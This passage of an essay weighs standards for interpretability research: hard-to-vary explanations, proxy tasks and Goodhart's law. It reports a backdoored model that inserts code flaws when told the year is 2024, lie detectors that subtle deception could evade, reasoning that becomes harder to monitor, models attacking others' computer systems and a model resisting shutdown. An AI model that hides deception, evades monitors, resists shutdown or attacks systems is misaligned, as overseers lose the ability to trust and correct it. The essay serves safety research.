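Suppose a theory holds that a single component carries out two tasks, and we think there is a 50% chance that we have found it. If we remove our candidate, both tasks should fail or neither should. Each task then has a ½ probability of failing, and the probability that both fail is also ½. If the failures were independent, that probability would be ¼. If both tasks fail, the co-explanation is log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or one bit.

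A good explanation should also be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. If people can keep adjusting an explanation to fit whatever they observe, its success means little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log *P*(*x*|*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k*(*E*) is its complexity. With both terms in bits, this is the two-part code from the weather example with the sign reversed, so a hard-to-vary explanation is one that no small edit could make into a better compression of the data. Sparse autoencoders may do badly here, because some of their features have little effect on the model's output and researchers can add more features without much justification. The definition has a weakness, however. It considers only small changes, so an explanation could pass even though a completely different one would be far better.

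Among current methods, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs higher overall than sparse autoencoders and circuits, which do worst on unifying different behaviours and appealing to general laws. They compare a researcher who only catalogues features to a biologist who names beetles without learning how they evolved.

These standards make disagreements clearer but don't always settle them. The virtues can conflict, and there is no formula for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count success on practical tasks as one kind of fruitfulness, so they can accept the DeepMind team's evidence. But they also want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that its intermediate steps match the model's own. The steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a useful tool, but it had no steps to match, so by this standard it explained very little.

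### When people optimise for the proxy

The DeepMind team's approach is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to maximise it. Their example is a lie detector that responds only when a model admits to itself that it is about to lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a set of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people more subtly. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways to do well on the task without meeting the real goal, and to change the task when they find one.

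It is difficult to judge an interpretability method when the examples it is tested on are artificial. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, Barez and colleagues report that a simple probe detected the trigger with an AUROC above 99%, which means that if we picked one case with the trigger and one without, the probe would give the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. The probe did very well on this proxy task, but we don't know whether deception that nobody had planted would be as easy to detect.

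Ambitious researchers face the same problem, since they also choose measures and try to improve their results on them. Gao expects to find flaws in his measures and replace them. A flawed measure of understanding may lead researchers to a false explanation, whereas a flawed proxy task may lead them to the wrong tool.

### Room for basic research

Another worry is that researchers who have to show results quickly will stop doing the work that matters most. The DeepMind team recommends setting a time limit for open-ended exploration, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task to test whether the insights are real. A commenter named Richard objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to be useful within ten years.

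The team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected work and thinks some of the field should do it. But the team expects researchers to do too much undirected work because they enjoy it. It describes the two weeks as a time to check progress, after which people can decide to continue. Another commenter, Rohin, replied to Richard that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small steps. Both sides can be right, because the question is how many people should do each kind of work. The team says it is hard to tell whether too many researchers are already trying to reverse-engineer networks.

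*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that mixing the two goals gives researchers the disadvantages of both. They spend extra effort looking inside the model, then compete with simpler methods that don't require it, so the projects that survive are the ones that improve a score. The post's example is a system that Anthropic announced in May 2026, which translates a model's activations into ordinary English. Anthropic warned that nobody can tell which part of the activations produced a given statement, and that the system might describe things that aren't there.

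The objection applies less to proxy tasks that test an explanation directly, which the DeepMind team also uses, because researchers need to have understood something to pass them. Two researchers working with the team suspected that a model can already stop and reconsider before it is trained to reason at length, but does so at the wrong times, and that the training mostly teaches it when to do so. They had the original model write the answers and used the trained one only to signal when to go back. This combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's advantage.

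Lindsey's team starts with a question or an odd behaviour, tries many things, and uses a measurable task mainly to check what it has found. Nanda and colleagues think this suits people with unusually good judgement and early access to new models. It might not suit a student working alone, who could easily spend a year on something that produces no useful result.

Anthropic has since moved closer to DeepMind's position. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that his team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how neural networks work. They now concentrate on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although they still do some basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents, including some in which its models attacked other people's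 computer systems. Another is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

This partly undermines the advice to try the simplest methods first. The investigation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown was easy because the model wrote down why it was confused. If models stop doing this, researchers will need to look inside them more often, even for modest purposes. The change at Anthropic doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, since a team might make the same choice just because it thinks time is short.

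### Matching the criterion to the purpose

Barez and colleagues recommend choosing methods according to their intended use. They think evidence from inside a model is most needed for finding intentions that its outputs don't reveal, learning how it produces a behaviour, establishing that it lacks an ability, and giving guarantees that cover untested inputs. For most other purposes, they consider such evidence a resource-intensive addition to ordinary testing.

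If the purpose is to forecast how a model will behave in ordinary use, we can score the forecasts the way we score weather forecasts. Someone who studies the model's internals should predict how often it will misbehave in a new set of real conversations, and we should compare her score with that of someone who used only past conversations. Her explanation needn't be complete, or even very good, as long as it improves the forecast. Studying the internals is most likely to help when the available tests don't represent ordinary use, as was the case for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

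Ruling out a behaviour takes much more evidence than finding it. If researchers have examined 30% of a model's computations and found no sign of deception, there could still be deception in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state how much they examined. Searching a simplified substitute for the model is not enough either, because the substitute may produce the same outputs in a different way.

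Blind tests like the auditing game can show how much a clean search is worth. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and our method finds nine out of ten planted goals and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%

This is useful but isn't a guarantee, and it assumes accidental goals are as easy to find as planted ones. Gao's strict standards make the most sense here, because anything an explanation leaves out could contain the behaviour we want to exclude. No current method can meet those standards for a large language model.

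To judge a repair, we should check whether the fault stays away under new conditions and whether the model's other abilities survive. Steering vectors often work less well on tasks only slightly different from those used to derive them, and users get no warning when the vectors stop working. We should also compare the repair with easier ones, such as a clearer instruction. In one project that the DeepMind team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang couldn't use an easier method, because they wanted to stop a model from learning something without changing its training data. They removed the directions for unwanted concepts from its activations during fine-tuning, which prevented some of the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on bad examples. They didn't need to understand the whole model, but understanding better why the method works might help us predict when it will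 fail.

Research meant to lead to further research has to be judged over a longer period. We can ask whether other people have used its ideas to make predictions or build tools that the original researchers hadn't thought of, and whether the same explanation covers several behaviours. The features for familiar names did quite well by this standard, since they gave researchers a new way to study why models make things up. Gao hopes to produce a version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, that people can fully interpret. It wouldn't help monitor the models people use today, but it would be a success if researchers learned from it how to do the same for GPT-2.
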